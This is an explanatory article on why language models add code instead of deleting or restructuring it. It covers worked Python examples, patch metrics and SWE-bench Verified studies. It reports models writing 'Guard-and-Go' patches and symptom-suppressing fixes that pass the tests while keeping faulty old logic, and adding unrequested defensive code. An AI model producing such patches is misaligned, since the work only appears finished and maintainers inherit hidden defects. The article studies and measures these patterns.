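# Additive bias in language-model code edits: why models add code instead of removing or restructuring it

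## What does it mean for a code edit to add, remove or restructure?

Additive bias in code editing is the tendency of language models to add code more often than the task requires, and to keep code that a programmer would have deleted or redesigned. Programmers now use language models, which are AI systems that produce text, including program code, to fix bugs, speed up slow functions and extend old software. Most of this work starts from existing code. The model can write new code alongside it, delete some of it, or restructure it. Versions of a program that behave identically in every test may still differ a lot in how fast they run and how hard they are to change.

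### One function, three edits

Consider a function that finds duplicates in a list of customer records. Each record is a pair of strings, a name and an email address, and the function compares every record with every record after it:

```python
def find_duplicates(records):
    duplicates = set()
    for i in range(len(records)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(records)):
            if records[i] is None or records[j] is None:
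                continue
            if records[i] == records[j]:
                duplicates.add(records[j])
    return duplicates
```

A list of n records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 records require about 50 million comparisons. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. The two lines about `None` are meant to skip empty records, but there are never any to skip because the step that loads the records from a file already removes empty rows.

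Now suppose that somebody asks a model to make the function faster. One possible edit stores earlier answers in a cache and adds a special case for short lists. A plus sign marks each added line:

```diff
+_cache = {}
 def find_duplicates(records):
+    if len(records) < 2:
+        return set()
+    key = tuple(records)
+    if key in _cache:
+        return _cache[key]
     duplicates = set()
     ...                      (both loops unchanged)
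+    _cache[key] = duplicates
     return duplicates
```

Programmers call such a record of added and removed lines a patch, or a diff. This one adds seven lines and removes none, so the function grows from nine lines to sixteen. The first call on a list of 10,000 records still makes all 50 million comparisons. A second call on the same list is fast because it looks up the stored answer, but if one record changes between the calls, the function makes all the comparisons again. The special case for short lists is redundant because the loops already return an empty set for a list of zero or one records. The cache also creates two new problems for the maintainer. It keeps a copy of every list it has received, so a long-running program slowly uses more memory. It also returns the same set object to every caller who asks about the same list, so a caller who empties that set also wipes the stored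 answer for everybody else.

A different edit throws out the pairwise comparison. It goes through the list once and keeps a set of the records it has already met:

```diff
 def find_duplicates(records):
+    seen = set()
     duplicates = set()
-    for i in range(len(records)):
-        for j in range(i + 1, len(records)):
-            if records[i] is None or records[j] is None:
-                continue
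-            if records[i] == records[j]:
-                duplicates.add(records[j])
+    for record in records:
+        if record is None:
+            continue
+        if record in seen:
+            duplicates.add(record)
+        seen.add(record)
     return duplicates
```

A lookup in a Python set takes about the same time whatever the set's size, so 10,000 records now need about 10,000 lookups, and doubling the list only doubles the work. This patch also adds seven lines, but it removes six, so the function is one line longer than before. The maintainer now reads one loop instead of two nested loops. A small drawback is that a set can hold only certain kinds of value. Pairs of strings work, but a programmer who later turns each record into a dictionary will get an error.

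The third edit deletes the check that the loading step has made pointless:

```diff
         for j in range(i + 1, len(records)):
-            if records[i] is None or records[j] is None:
-                continue
             if records[i] == records[j]:
```

The function shrinks to seven lines, so there is less to read. It still makes 50 million comparisons, and its running time still quadruples when the list doubles, but it runs somewhat faster because it no longer does two checks for empty records before each comparison. However, it now relies on the loading step to keep out empty records. If a colleague later changes that step to let them through, the function will count two empty records as duplicates of each other.

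### Why all three pass the same tests

A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A plausible suite for this function might look like this:

```python
a = ("Ann", "ann@example.org")
b = ("Bo", "bo@example.org")

def test_find_duplicates():
    assert find_duplicates([a, b, a]) == {a}
    assert find_duplicates([a, b]) == set()
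    assert find_duplicates([]) == set()
```

The original function and all three edited versions pass the tests, which compare outputs on tiny inputs. The tests don't time the function on 10,000 records or analyze its source code, so a useless special case or a leftover check doesn't affect the result. A programmer could write tests that distinguish the versions. A strict time limit on a long list of distinct records would fail every version except the single pass with a set. A test with two empty records would fail only the version without the check, even though the loading step prevents such a list from occurring in practice.

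### The three kinds of edit

Adding the cache is an additive edit, one that mainly introduces new code and leaves the existing logic in place. Deleting the pointless check is a subtractive edit, one that mainly removes code without replacing it. Switching to a single pass with a set is a restructuring edit, one that replaces or reorganises existing logic, which may mean a new algorithm, data structure or division into functions. The first two definitions include "mainly" because real patches mix these types. For example, a programmer might switch to the set and drop the check in the same patch.

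The contrast between adding and subtracting comes from psychology, where Adams and colleagues used it in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021) to study how people improve objects, ideas and situations. Santagata and De Nobili applied it to language models in *More is More* (2024). They call a transformation additive if the result has more elements than the original, and subtractive if it has fewer. This works well for Lego towers, one of their test cases, but less well for code. If the elements are lines, the set version counts as additive because it is one line longer than the original, even though it discards the entire method of comparing pairs. Classifying code edits therefore requires the third category, restructuring, and a check of what happened to the old logic as well as whether the file grew.

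Restructuring is close to what programmers call refactoring, but the two are not the same. *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) defines a refactoring as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify without changing its observable behaviour. This defines refactoring by its purpose and outcome, so deleting the pointless check counts as refactoring even though the edit is subtractive. Conversely, restructuring a function to fix a bug is not refactoring, because the fix changes the function's observable behaviour.

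An edit's size is separate from its kind. Putting `if records is None: return set()` at the top of the function is an additive edit that takes two lines in the usual layout. Rebuilding a module of several hundred lines around a new data structure is still restructuring, even though the patch is enormous. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) study size more than kind. They use "over-editing" to mean a correct repair that changes more code than the smallest fix needs. Their example is a function in which one boundary is off by one. The smallest fix changes a single line, but a patch by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deletes five lines and inserts 60, which validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both patches pass the same five tests.

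That patch is both oversized and mostly additive, but an edit can be one without the other. A model that needlessly rewrites a correct function from scratch is over-editing, but the edit is restructuring because none of the old logic remains. A two-line guard around a statement that should have been removed is additive but small. Zhu and colleagues warn that a short patch can still add branches and nesting, so they measure added complexity as well as the amount of changed code.

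### When adding becomes a bias

Many tasks call for new code. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes code editing by instruction as a function M(c, I) → c′, where the model M takes the original code c and an instruction I and returns the modified code c′. The instruction may ask for a new feature, the removal of an old one, a bug fix or a different kind of solution. If it says "let the user export the duplicates to a spreadsheet", the right patch will consist almost entirely of additions, which should not count against the model. Zhu and colleagues exclude feature work and architectural redesign from their study because broad changes are intentional there.

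Cassano and colleagues also sort edits by purpose. Corrective edits fix errors, perfective edits enhance existing features, and adaptive edits meet new requirements. An edit's purpose narrows down whether it adds, removes or restructures code, but rarely determines it. A corrective edit may add a missing check or delete a line that doesn't belong. All three edits to `find_duplicates` are perfective.

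Additive bias means a tendency to choose additive edits more often than the task, or a sound reference solution, warrants. Suppose developers solve 100 tasks, and 60 of their patches mainly add code. A model whose patches mainly add code on those same 60 tasks shows no additive bias by this measure. If its patches mainly add code on 85 of the 100, it does, provided the developers' solutions are sound. A single edit can't show a bias. The cache in the example looks like a poor answer to "make this faster", but it would be reasonable in a program that repeatedly queries the same unchanged list.

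Researchers usually compare a model's edit with the developer patch, the change that a human programmer wrote for the same problem. Most problems have more than one good solution, so Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, treat the patch as a reference and not as the only right answer. They do not count a mismatch in one task as an error, but look for patterns that recur across many tasks and several models.

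They also coined two narrower terms. Deletion avoidance is the tendency to keep code that the intended edit requires removing. Guard-and-Go is a patch that keeps the logic the developer removed and adds a condition or bypass around it. In their opening example, a developer deletes an obsolete assignment, while a model working on the same issue keeps the assignment but puts it under an `else`, so it runs only in some cases. Both patches pass the same tests. Over-deletion is the opposite mistake, removing more code than the edit requires.

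These terms describe observable behaviour in patches, not what goes on inside a model. Ebrahimi and colleagues state that they do not mean intent, and "bias" has the same limited sense when applied to additions. Real patches mix added and removed lines, so deciding whether one is mainly an addition, a removal or a restructuring is harder than the toy example suggests.

### Coding agents and SWE-bench Verified

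In the simplest case, a model is given one function and returns an edited version. Much of the evidence, however, comes from coding agents, which work on whole projects. A coding agent is a language model together with a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Examples include Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are commercial, and OpenHands, which comes from researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model; other researchers say "harness". The core of the scaffold is a loop, which *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes as follows: the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out the action the model proposes, observes the result and starts again.

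The scaffold can matter a great deal. The same paper cites a test on 50 tasks in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. The exact ratio is unreliable because those scores represent only one and six solved tasks, but the difference is a good reason not to attribute everything an agent's patches have in common to the model alone. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare only patches from agents that ran in OpenHands, so that differences between scaffolds aren't confused with differences between models.

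Many studies take their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI describes how it works in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Each task starts from an issue on GitHub, where many programmers host their code and discuss its faults, and from the change that the project's developers made to resolve that issue. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The rest pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has not broken anything else. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes all the tests.

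One of OpenAI's examples concerns SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reports that a function named `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it uses a variable before giving it a value. The deciding test calls `kernS` on that input and checks that it returns the right expression. A patch could pass this test by adding a default value or by reorganising the function so that the problem can't arise. Either patch gets the same score as long as the other tests still pass.

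The "Verified" in the name means that people checked the tasks. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and the screening removed 68.3% of them, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests might reject valid solutions. Even so, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It is still useful for studying additive bias because every task includes a developer's patch to compare with the model's. However, Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that it concentrates on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects, so evidence about slow code or large redesigns has to come from other tests.

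## How is an edit measured as additive, subtractive or restructuring?

The crudest measure is the number of lines a patch adds and removes. Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code, prints these counts for any patch. For `find_duplicates`, the cache patch scores +7/−0, the set patch +7/−6 and the deleted check +0/−2. Researchers can collect these counts for thousands of patches in any programming language. In this example the counts even suggest the right classification, since one patch only adds lines, one only removes them and one does both.

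A line-by-line diff records only added and deleted lines, so it can't show that a line was changed or moved. Correcting one character appears as a deletion and an addition. Moving a 40-line function to another file appears as 40 of each, even though the programmer neither wrote nor discarded any code. In a dissertation on code review, Brito tested a tool that recognises operations such as moving a function and marks them in the diff. The average number of lines a reviewer had to read fell from 14.5 to 2 for edits that move code, and from 113 to 55 for edits that extract part of a function into a new one.

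Some researchers add the counts together, which loses the direction of the change. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, asked coding agents to refactor the same code ten times in a row. They sum the added, deleted and edited lines and divide by the size of the starting code. Dividing by size lets them compare small programs with large ones, but an agent that writes 100 lines gets the same score as one that deletes 100.

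### The bloat ratio

A 60-line patch may be far too long for one bug and reasonable for another, so Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, 2026) divide the length of the model's patch by the length of the developer patch for the same task. They call this the bloat ratio and count a patch as bloated if its ratio exceeds 1.5.

They measure length in characters and include only tasks the model solved. Before measuring, they strip both patches of new files, test changes and anything that isn't Python, because agents often leave behind scripts they wrote to reproduce the bug. They report the share of bloated patches as well as the average ratio, since a few very large patches can inflate the average.

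The ratio still doesn't show whether an edit adds, removes or restructures code. The text of a patch includes the removed lines, so a model that deletes a long obsolete function produces a long patch. An additive patch can also be short. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared 91 passing Guard-and-Go patches by Claude Opus 4.5 with the developer patches, and found that 41 had fewer lines and 30 had more. If an agent puts a needless wrapper class in a new file, the cleaning step also removes that whole file from the count.

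### Comparing named elements instead of lines

A tool has to parse the code to tell a rename from a deletion plus an addition. A parser turns program text into a syntax tree, in which a file contains classes, a class contains functions and a function contains statements. *RefDiff* (Silva and Valente, 2017) describes a tool of the same name that compares only the upper levels of the tree. The tool lists the classes, methods (functions that belong to a class) and fields (a class's variables) in the changed files before and after the edit, then tries to match items in the first list with items in the second.

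RefDiff treats two methods as the same if they have the same name and parameters and are in corresponding classes. It reports a rename if the names differ, the classes correspond and their code is similar enough to pass a threshold. Each old method can match only one new method, so if it resembles two, with similarity scores of 0.5 and 0.8, RefDiff matches it to the one that scored 0.8. It reports an extraction only if the new method matches no old one, the old method still exists and calls the new one, and the new method's code resembles part of the old method's code.

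Silva and Valente tested RefDiff on 448 known refactorings in seven Java projects. It found 88% of them, and every refactoring it reported was real. Silva (2020) reports 96% precision and 80% recall for a later version that handles several programming languages. A rename that RefDiff misses still looks like one deleted element and one added element, so the tool reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

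Jiang and colleagues apply RefDiff to coding agents' edits. In their example, an agent editing a calculator class renames the method `sum` to `total` and moves the addition into a new method, `add`. A comparison of method names alone would count two methods added and one deleted. RefDiff links `sum` to `total`, so only `add` counts as new and nothing counts as deleted. These links let Jiang and colleagues count how often an agent extracts code into new functions and how often it does the reverse, inlining, by folding a function back into the code that calls it.

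RefDiff compares code only down to the level of the function, because its developers consider statements and local variables too fine-grained for studying refactoring. If an agent added six guards to an existing method, RefDiff would report only that the method was edited. RefactoringMiner matches individual statements, and its version 2.0 also detects refactorings inside a method, according to *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026). The same study points out that tools that examine one commit at a time don't detect a refactoring spread over several, which matters for agents that commit their work in small steps.

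Finer matching also creates more chances for wrong matches. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) compares RefactoringMiner with two versions of GumTree, another tool for comparing syntax trees. RefactoringMiner was the most accurate on every type of refactoring examined, while the "greedy" version of GumTree often matched parts of expressions that didn't correspond.

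### Deletion recall and deletion precision

None of these measures shows whether a model removed the particular code that had to go. For that, Ebrahimi and colleagues compare the places where the developer and the model delete lines. Let G be the set of locations that the developer deleted and M the set that the model deleted. Then

deletion recall R = |G ∩ M| / |G|

deletion precision P = |G ∩ M| / |M|

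Recall is the share of the developer's deletions that the model also made, and precision is the share of the model's deletions that the developer also made. A model that deleted the whole file would have perfect recall but very low precision.

Here is a small function with numbered lines:

```text
1  def clean_name(name):
2      name = name.strip()
3      table = load_accent_table()
4      for accented, plain in table:
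5          name = name.replace(accented, plain)
6      log(name)
7      return name.title()
```

A user complains that "José" comes out as "Jose". The developer deletes lines 3 to 5, which replace the accented letters, and moves the `log` call to the top so that the log shows the name as the user typed it. A model makes the replacement optional instead:

```diff
-def clean_name(name):
+def clean_name(name, keep_accents=True):
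     name = name.strip()
-    table = load_accent_table()
+    table = [] if keep_accents else load_accent_table()
     for accented, plain in table:
         ...                      (rest unchanged)
```

Both versions now return "José". The developer patch removes lines 3, 4, 5 and 6, but line 6 reappears at the top of the function, so G = {3, 4, 5}. The model's patch removes lines 1 and 3, so M = {1, 3}. Only line 3 is in both sets, so recall is 1/3 and precision is 1/2.

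Ebrahimi and colleagues exclude lines like line 6, which the developer removes and adds back within the same function, class or module, because the developer moved the code rather than deleting it. If line 6 counted, recall would fall to 1/4, penalizing the model for keeping a call that the developer also kept.

The credit for line 3 is too generous, though, because the model only rewrote that line and kept the call to `load_accent_table`. A patch records every rewritten line as a deletion, so recall can overstate how much code a model removed.

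Ebrahimi and colleagues compute recall for each task and then average across tasks, so every task has equal weight. Suppose a model misses a one-line deletion in one task and makes all of a 20-line deletion in another. Averaging over tasks gives 50%, while pooling the lines gives 20/21, or 95%, which hides the failed task. In their data, on the tasks that all five models solved, the highest recall is 71.7% when averaged over tasks, but no model removed more than 51.6% of the pooled lines. The gap implies that models reproduce large deletions less completely than small ones.

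Recall can be low because the model failed to find the code or because it found the code and left it. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore also check whether the model edited the right file, and the function, class or module that contains the line. If the model edited the right function, it is less likely to have been looking in the wrong place, although it may not have considered every line there.

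### Labels from a language model

It is hard to tell from counts alone whether a new condition bypasses old logic or a new loop replaces an old algorithm. Someone has to read the patch, and when there are thousands of patches, another language model usually does the reading. *RefModel* (2025) detects refactorings with a language model that needs only a one-sentence definition of each type, whereas older tools need hand-written rules.

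Ebrahimi and colleagues used a model called MiniMax-M2.7 to sort 2,358 patches by strategy. It received the issue, the developer patch, the model's patch and some precomputed facts about deletions, and chose one of three labels:

- Delete-and-Replace: the patch removes or replaces most of the logic that the developer removed.
- Guard-and-Go: the patch keeps that logic behind a new condition or bypass.
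- Non-reference alternative: the patch does neither and solves the problem somewhere else.

The classifier had to quote lines from each patch as evidence, and the researchers rejected any label whose quoted lines weren't in the patch. This catches invented evidence, but a label can still be wrong when the quotation is real. The researchers also divided Guard-and-Go into ten finer forms. One author checked five examples of each and found that all 50 fitted their definitions, but confirming existing labels is an easier test than labelling the patches from scratch.

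In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) study evolutionary program search, a loop in which a model proposes variants of a program, an evaluator scores them and the better ones become parents of further variants. They have no developer patch to compare with, so they label the change from each parent to its child. They sort the over 10,000 such edits in their dataset, EvoTrace, into nine types. The right-hand column below, which isn't part of their study, gives the closest match for each type among additive, subtractive and restructuring edits.

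| Edit type | What the edit does | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Adds a component next to existing ones, which stay | Additive |
| Pruning | Removes a code path, phase or feature | Subtractive |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core block with a different approach | Restructuring |
| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing its behaviour | Restructuring |
| Efficiency | Gets the same results at lower cost, for example with a cache or a partial sort | Additive or restructuring |
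| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside library | Additive or subtractive |
| Bug fix | Corrects a defect, such as a missing guard or a wrong sign | Depends on the fix |
| Local refinement | Changes a detail inside a routine that keeps its role | Depends on the change |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers or settings only | None |

Only the top four types point to a single kind of edit (additive, subtractive or restructuring), and 67.4% of the edits carry at least two labels. Pelleriti and colleagues' example of pruning deletes an entire final phase of a search program but also adjusts several numbers. So a researcher can't determine whether search mostly adds code by counting the Composition labels and subtracting the Pruning ones.

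To check the labels, the study's first author labelled 200 edits without seeing what the judge, a DeepSeek model, had chosen. The two sets of labels were identical for 74.5% of the edits. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The correction is important for rare labels. If two people each label a random 5% of edits, they will agree on 90.5% of all the edits, nearly always because neither used the label. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Average kappa over the nine types was 0.77, which researchers usually call substantial, although the study singles out External dependency as a failure.

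The result is good enough to compare common types across thousands of edits, but not to trust the label on any one edit, since about a quarter of the edits had at least one disagreement. The only human reader had proposed the first version of the categories, so the check shows that the judge applies them much as that person does. Programmers outside the study might classify the edits differently. The 200 edits also came from only three of the 121 search runs.

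### The duplicate-records edits, measured

In this hypothetical example, the developer made `find_duplicates` faster by switching to a set, so the set version is the developer patch in the table. One model added the cache, and another deleted the check. The bloat ratios are based on the number of characters in added and removed lines, and the labels in the last two rows come from applying the definitions by hand.

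| Measure | Add a cache | Switch to a set | Delete the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added / removed | 7 / 0 | 7 / 6 | 0 / 2 |
| Bloat ratio | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Functions or classes added / removed | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Deletion recall | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Deletion precision | Undefined | 100% | 100% |
| Strategy | Guard-and-Go | Delete-and-Replace | Non-reference alternative |
| EvoTrace types | Composition, Efficiency | Architectural change, Efficiency | Pruning |

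The cache patch is the only purely additive one of the three, yet its bloat ratio is far below 1.5. A patch that replaces an algorithm lists both the old lines and the new ones, so a patch that leaves the old algorithm in place is short by comparison. RefDiff's kind of analysis can't distinguish the three, because each edits the inside of one function. Deletion recall ranks the deleted check above the cache, although neither patch touches the slow pairwise comparison. The deleted check's 33% recall also depends on how the researcher treats indentation. The developer patch deletes a `continue` and adds another with less indentation. If the researcher ignores indentation, that line counts as moved, and recall drops from 2/6 to 1/5.

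If the developer had only deleted the check, the cache patch would have a bloat ratio of 1.9 and the set patch 5.1. Both would count as bloated, and the set patch would look much worse even though its algorithm is better. The set patch would also get a deletion recall of 100%, because it removes both lines that the developer deleted. But its new loop also checks for empty records, so the logic that the developer wanted to remove is still there.

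### One developer's patch is not the only answer

The main objection to the bloat ratio, deletion recall and the three strategy labels is that they all compare a model with one developer's choice. Some methods make this worse. Wang and colleagues asked language models to explain why certain patches were longer than the developer's. They told the models to assume that the developer's patch was minimal and optimal, and to give at least one reason for the extra length, so the models couldn't conclude that the longer patch was better.

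The extra code in a longer patch may handle a case that the developer ignored. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues asked two judges whether patches that passed all the tests behaved differently from the developer's patch, and both judges found a difference in 57% of them. Wang and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the patches wrong, since the issue may not specify the behaviour.

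The patterns that Ebrahimi and colleagues look for across many tasks show more than a difference in taste only if they run in one direction. If models and developers merely had different tastes, models would delete code that developers keep about as often as they keep code that developers delete. Recall alone can't test this, because it covers only the developer's deletions. Precision covers the model's deletions, and on the tasks that all five models solved, mean precision was 66% to 74%, close to the mean recall of 65% to 72%. If models deleted far fewer lines than developers, precision would normally be well above recall. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that every model deletes less than the developer, but the averages for the solved tasks don't establish this. Models could have deleted about as many lines as developers, partly in different places, especially since every rewritten line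 counts as a deletion.

The case that models avoid deleting code therefore depends more on what they write in place of the missing deletions. If patches by different models for different projects repeatedly keep the old logic behind a new condition, a difference in taste is a less likely explanation. It would help to know how often human developers do the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare their models with a single developer patch per task, so there is no human figure to compare with a recall of 70%. A second developer could fix the same issues without seeing the first one's patches, and the recall between the two would show how much disagreement is normal.

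Another way to address the objection is to require removal explicitly. For 34 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote extra tests that fail if a specific piece of code is still present. The developer patch still determines which piece that is, so a model with a valid alternative can fail. They also built CanItDelete, a set of tasks whose instructions ask only for a deletion. A model that keeps the code in these tasks has not followed the instruction, so its edit is not a valid alternative.

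## When a bug fix calls for removing code, do models remove it?

In bug fixes that pass all the tests, models often delete everything the developer deleted, but in at least a quarter of cases they leave most of the old code in place. The main evidence comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues, who compared the developer patches on SWE-bench Verified with patches by five models running in OpenHands (GLM-4.6, GPT-5, Kimi-K2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Salesforce's SAGE).

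In 377 of the 500 tasks, the developer patch deletes at least one line of Python code outside the test files and doesn't restore it in the same function, class or module. The number is high partly because rewritten lines count as deletions.

A fair comparison also needs the same tasks for every model, since some fixes require much larger deletions than others. The researchers therefore kept only the 197 tasks that all five models solved and the 57 that all five failed, excluding the 123 that only some solved.

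### How many of the developer's deletions the models made

| Model | Mean deletion recall, 197 solved tasks | Mean deletion recall, 57 failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.7% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 29.9% |
| Salesforce SAGE | 68.0% | 27.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.5% | 24.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 65.2% | 19.8% |

Among solved tasks, median recall was 100% for all five models, so each model made every deletion in at least half of the tasks it solved. A minority of tasks with very low recall pulled the averages down to around 68%. In the lowest quarter of tasks, recall was at most 39% for Opus 4.5 and at most 20% for Kimi-K2.

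Recall is much lower on the failed tasks, but the missing deletions may not have caused the failures. A model that misunderstands a bug will usually edit the wrong code, and the failed tasks may be harder. Still, deletion precision on these tasks was higher than recall for every model (47.0% against 30.4% for Opus 4.5), which suggests that the models deleted less code than the developers did. On the solved tasks, precision was much closer to recall, at 1 to 5 percentage points above it for four models and 2 points below it for SAGE.

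All five submissions date from July to November 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them. But when Ebrahimi and colleagues ran four newer models on 34 tasks with added tests that require removal, a third of the patches that passed the original tests still kept the targeted code.

### Failure to find the code explains only part of the gap

In the 197 solved tasks, the models nearly always edited the right file but often left the line itself in place:

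| What the model did | Share of the developer's deletions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Edited the file that contains the line | 92.5% to 94.4% |
| Edited the function, class or module that contains the line | 68.1% to 74.4% |
| Removed the line itself | 44.6% to 51.6% |

These figures pool the lines from all 197 tasks. Using the midpoint of each range, the models removed about 48 of every 100 lines. Of the rest, about 7 were in files the models never edited, another 22 were in functions, classes or modules they never edited, and about 23 were in places they edited without removing the line.

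So failure to find the code could account for at most a little over half of the missing deletions. It probably accounts for fewer, because a model may find the right function and still decide to fix the bug somewhere else. On the other hand, a class or module can be hundreds of lines long, so a model may have edited it without noticing the line that needed to be removed.

### Guard-and-Go

Models that leave the old logic in place often add a condition that steers the reported case around it. Suppose a function formats the headings of a report, and a user complains that "NASA budget" comes out as "Nasa Budget". The developer decides that the program shouldn't change the writer's capitals at all, and deletes the line that does so:

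```diff
 def format_heading(text):
     text = text.strip()
-    text = text.title()
     return text
```

A Guard-and-Go patch keeps that line and adds an exception for headings that contain a word in capitals:

```diff
 def format_heading(text):
     text = text.strip()
+    if any(word.isupper() for word in text.split()):
+        return text
     text = text.title()
     return text
```

Both versions pass a test that checks "NASA budget", but the guarded version still turns "iPhone sales" into "Iphone Sales" because neither word is entirely in capitals. The next maintainer also has to work out why the function has two paths and whether it needs both.

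Adding a guard is sometimes at least as good a fix as deleting code. With the condition `if not text.islower()`, the function would leave "NASA budget" and "iPhone sales" unchanged and still turn "budget report" into "Budget Report", which the developer's version no longer does. If the issue doesn't mention lower-case headings, either fix is valid, but the guarded one gets a deletion recall of zero.

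Among the 2,358 patches that Ebrahimi and colleagues classified, both passing and failing, Guard-and-Go was the second most common strategy:

| Strategy | Patches that passed the tests | Number of patches | Share of all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-Replace | 85.2% | 1,197 | 50.8% |
| Guard-and-Go | 72.2% | 684 | 29.0% |
| Non-reference alternative | 39.6% | 477 | 20.2% |

Among the 1,703 patches that passed, 494 were Guard-and-Go, which is also 29.0%. Each of the five models produced between 91 and 120 of them, so the pattern isn't specific to one model. Delete-and-Replace was the most common approach, at about 60% of the passing patches.

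The pass rates don't show that a model would have solved more tasks by deleting more. The models may have used different strategies on different kinds of task. A patch that resembles the developer's fix is also likely to pass tests written for that fix, while many of the patches that differ from it may come from models that misdiagnosed the bug. Still, patches that keep the old logic pass nearly three-quarters of the time.

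The language model that labelled the patches also assigned 550 of the 684 Guard-and-Go patches to one of the ten finer forms:

| Form | What the patch does | Share of the 550 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained Path as Live Fallback | Handles the reported case separately and leaves the old logic as the default for everything else | 40.2% | 68.3% |
| Special-Case Carve-Out Bypass | Adds a branch, or loosens a requirement, for one category of input | 17.3% | 52.6% |
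| Missing-Element Existence Bypass | Returns a default value if something the old logic needs is absent | 10.9% | 81.7% |
| Failure-Site Symptom Patch | Suppresses the error where it appears and leaves its source alone | 9.3% | 66.7% |
| Exception Capture Bypass | Catches errors from the old logic and returns a default value | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| Five rarer forms | For example, correct a wrong result after the old code has computed it | 14.5% | 79% |

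The heading example shows the most common form. The old line still runs for every heading without a word in capitals, so any other bug in it remains. In one of the rarer forms, the guard diverts the input so that the old branch can never run. People reading the code still have to read that dead branch, but they don't have to maintain a second behaviour.

The 29% figure depends on a language model's labels and may be imprecise. This classifier labelled patches for nearly all of the 500 tasks, but only 377 tasks have a deletion that meets the researchers' condition. Five models wrote the patches, so those 377 tasks can account for at most 1,885 of the 2,358 labelled patches. At least 473 come from tasks where the developer removed little or nothing that a model could have kept. If the classifier labelled some of these Guard-and-Go, it applied the definition too loosely. If it labelled none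 of them that way, the models used Guard-and-Go in more than 29% of the patches where it was possible.

The ten forms also don't cover every Guard-and-Go patch. Going by the published pass rates, about 124 of the 134 patches that fit none of the forms passed their tests, which is a quarter of all passing Guard-and-Go patches.

### Guard-and-Go patches are not always larger

Overall, 61.1% of the passing Guard-and-Go patches, which keep the old logic and add a condition, had more added and deleted lines than the developer's patch, and the median patch was 1.67 times as long. The share of larger patches varied widely by model. It was 97.8% for GLM-4.6, 81.5% for Kimi-K2, 50.0% for SAGE, 48.3% for GPT-5 and 33.0% for Opus 4.5. For the last three models combined, it was 44%.

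The GLM-4.6 figure may be weak evidence about guards. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) reports edits to tests or bug-reproduction scripts in 320 of the 341 tasks solved by what appears to be the same submission. Such edits can make a patch much longer than the developer's even if the fix itself is short.

Opus 4.5 had the highest deletion recall of the five models but produced about as many passing Guard-and-Go patches as GLM-4.6 and Kimi-K2. A two-line guard is often the shortest way to make a failing test pass, so a reviewer who looks only for oversized patches will miss many of these patches.

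### How bloated are patches across the leaderboard?

Other researchers have measured patch size but not what happened to the old logic. Wang and colleagues calculated the bloat ratio for models that all ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple scaffold. For every model, more than 15% of the patches for solved tasks were bloated, meaning over 1.5 times as long as the developer's. Newer models tended to have a larger share of bloated patches and a higher average ratio. The average ratio had little correlation with the share of tasks a model solved.

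Wang and colleagues used two language models to judge why some patches were longer. The judges attributed the extra length to wordy code in around 60% of the longer patches, changes beyond the scope of the issue in 50% to 65%, overly defensive code (such as needless checks and error handling) in 20% to 30%, and needless abstractions (such as wrappers) in about 10%. These shares are probably too high, because the judges had to find at least one fault in every patch. Even so, defensive code and needless abstractions seem to explain less of the extra length than wordiness does.

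Luo and colleagues studied 28 systems on the leaderboard as of November 2025. All 28 changed more lines on average than the developers did. The median system changed 122% more lines, and its net growth (lines added minus lines deleted) was 81% larger. It also added 44% more cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code).

Leftover tests and scripts account for some of that. Five of the 28 systems left no such files in any solved task. All five still changed more lines than the developers, by 18% to 98%, but three added less cyclomatic complexity than the developers did.

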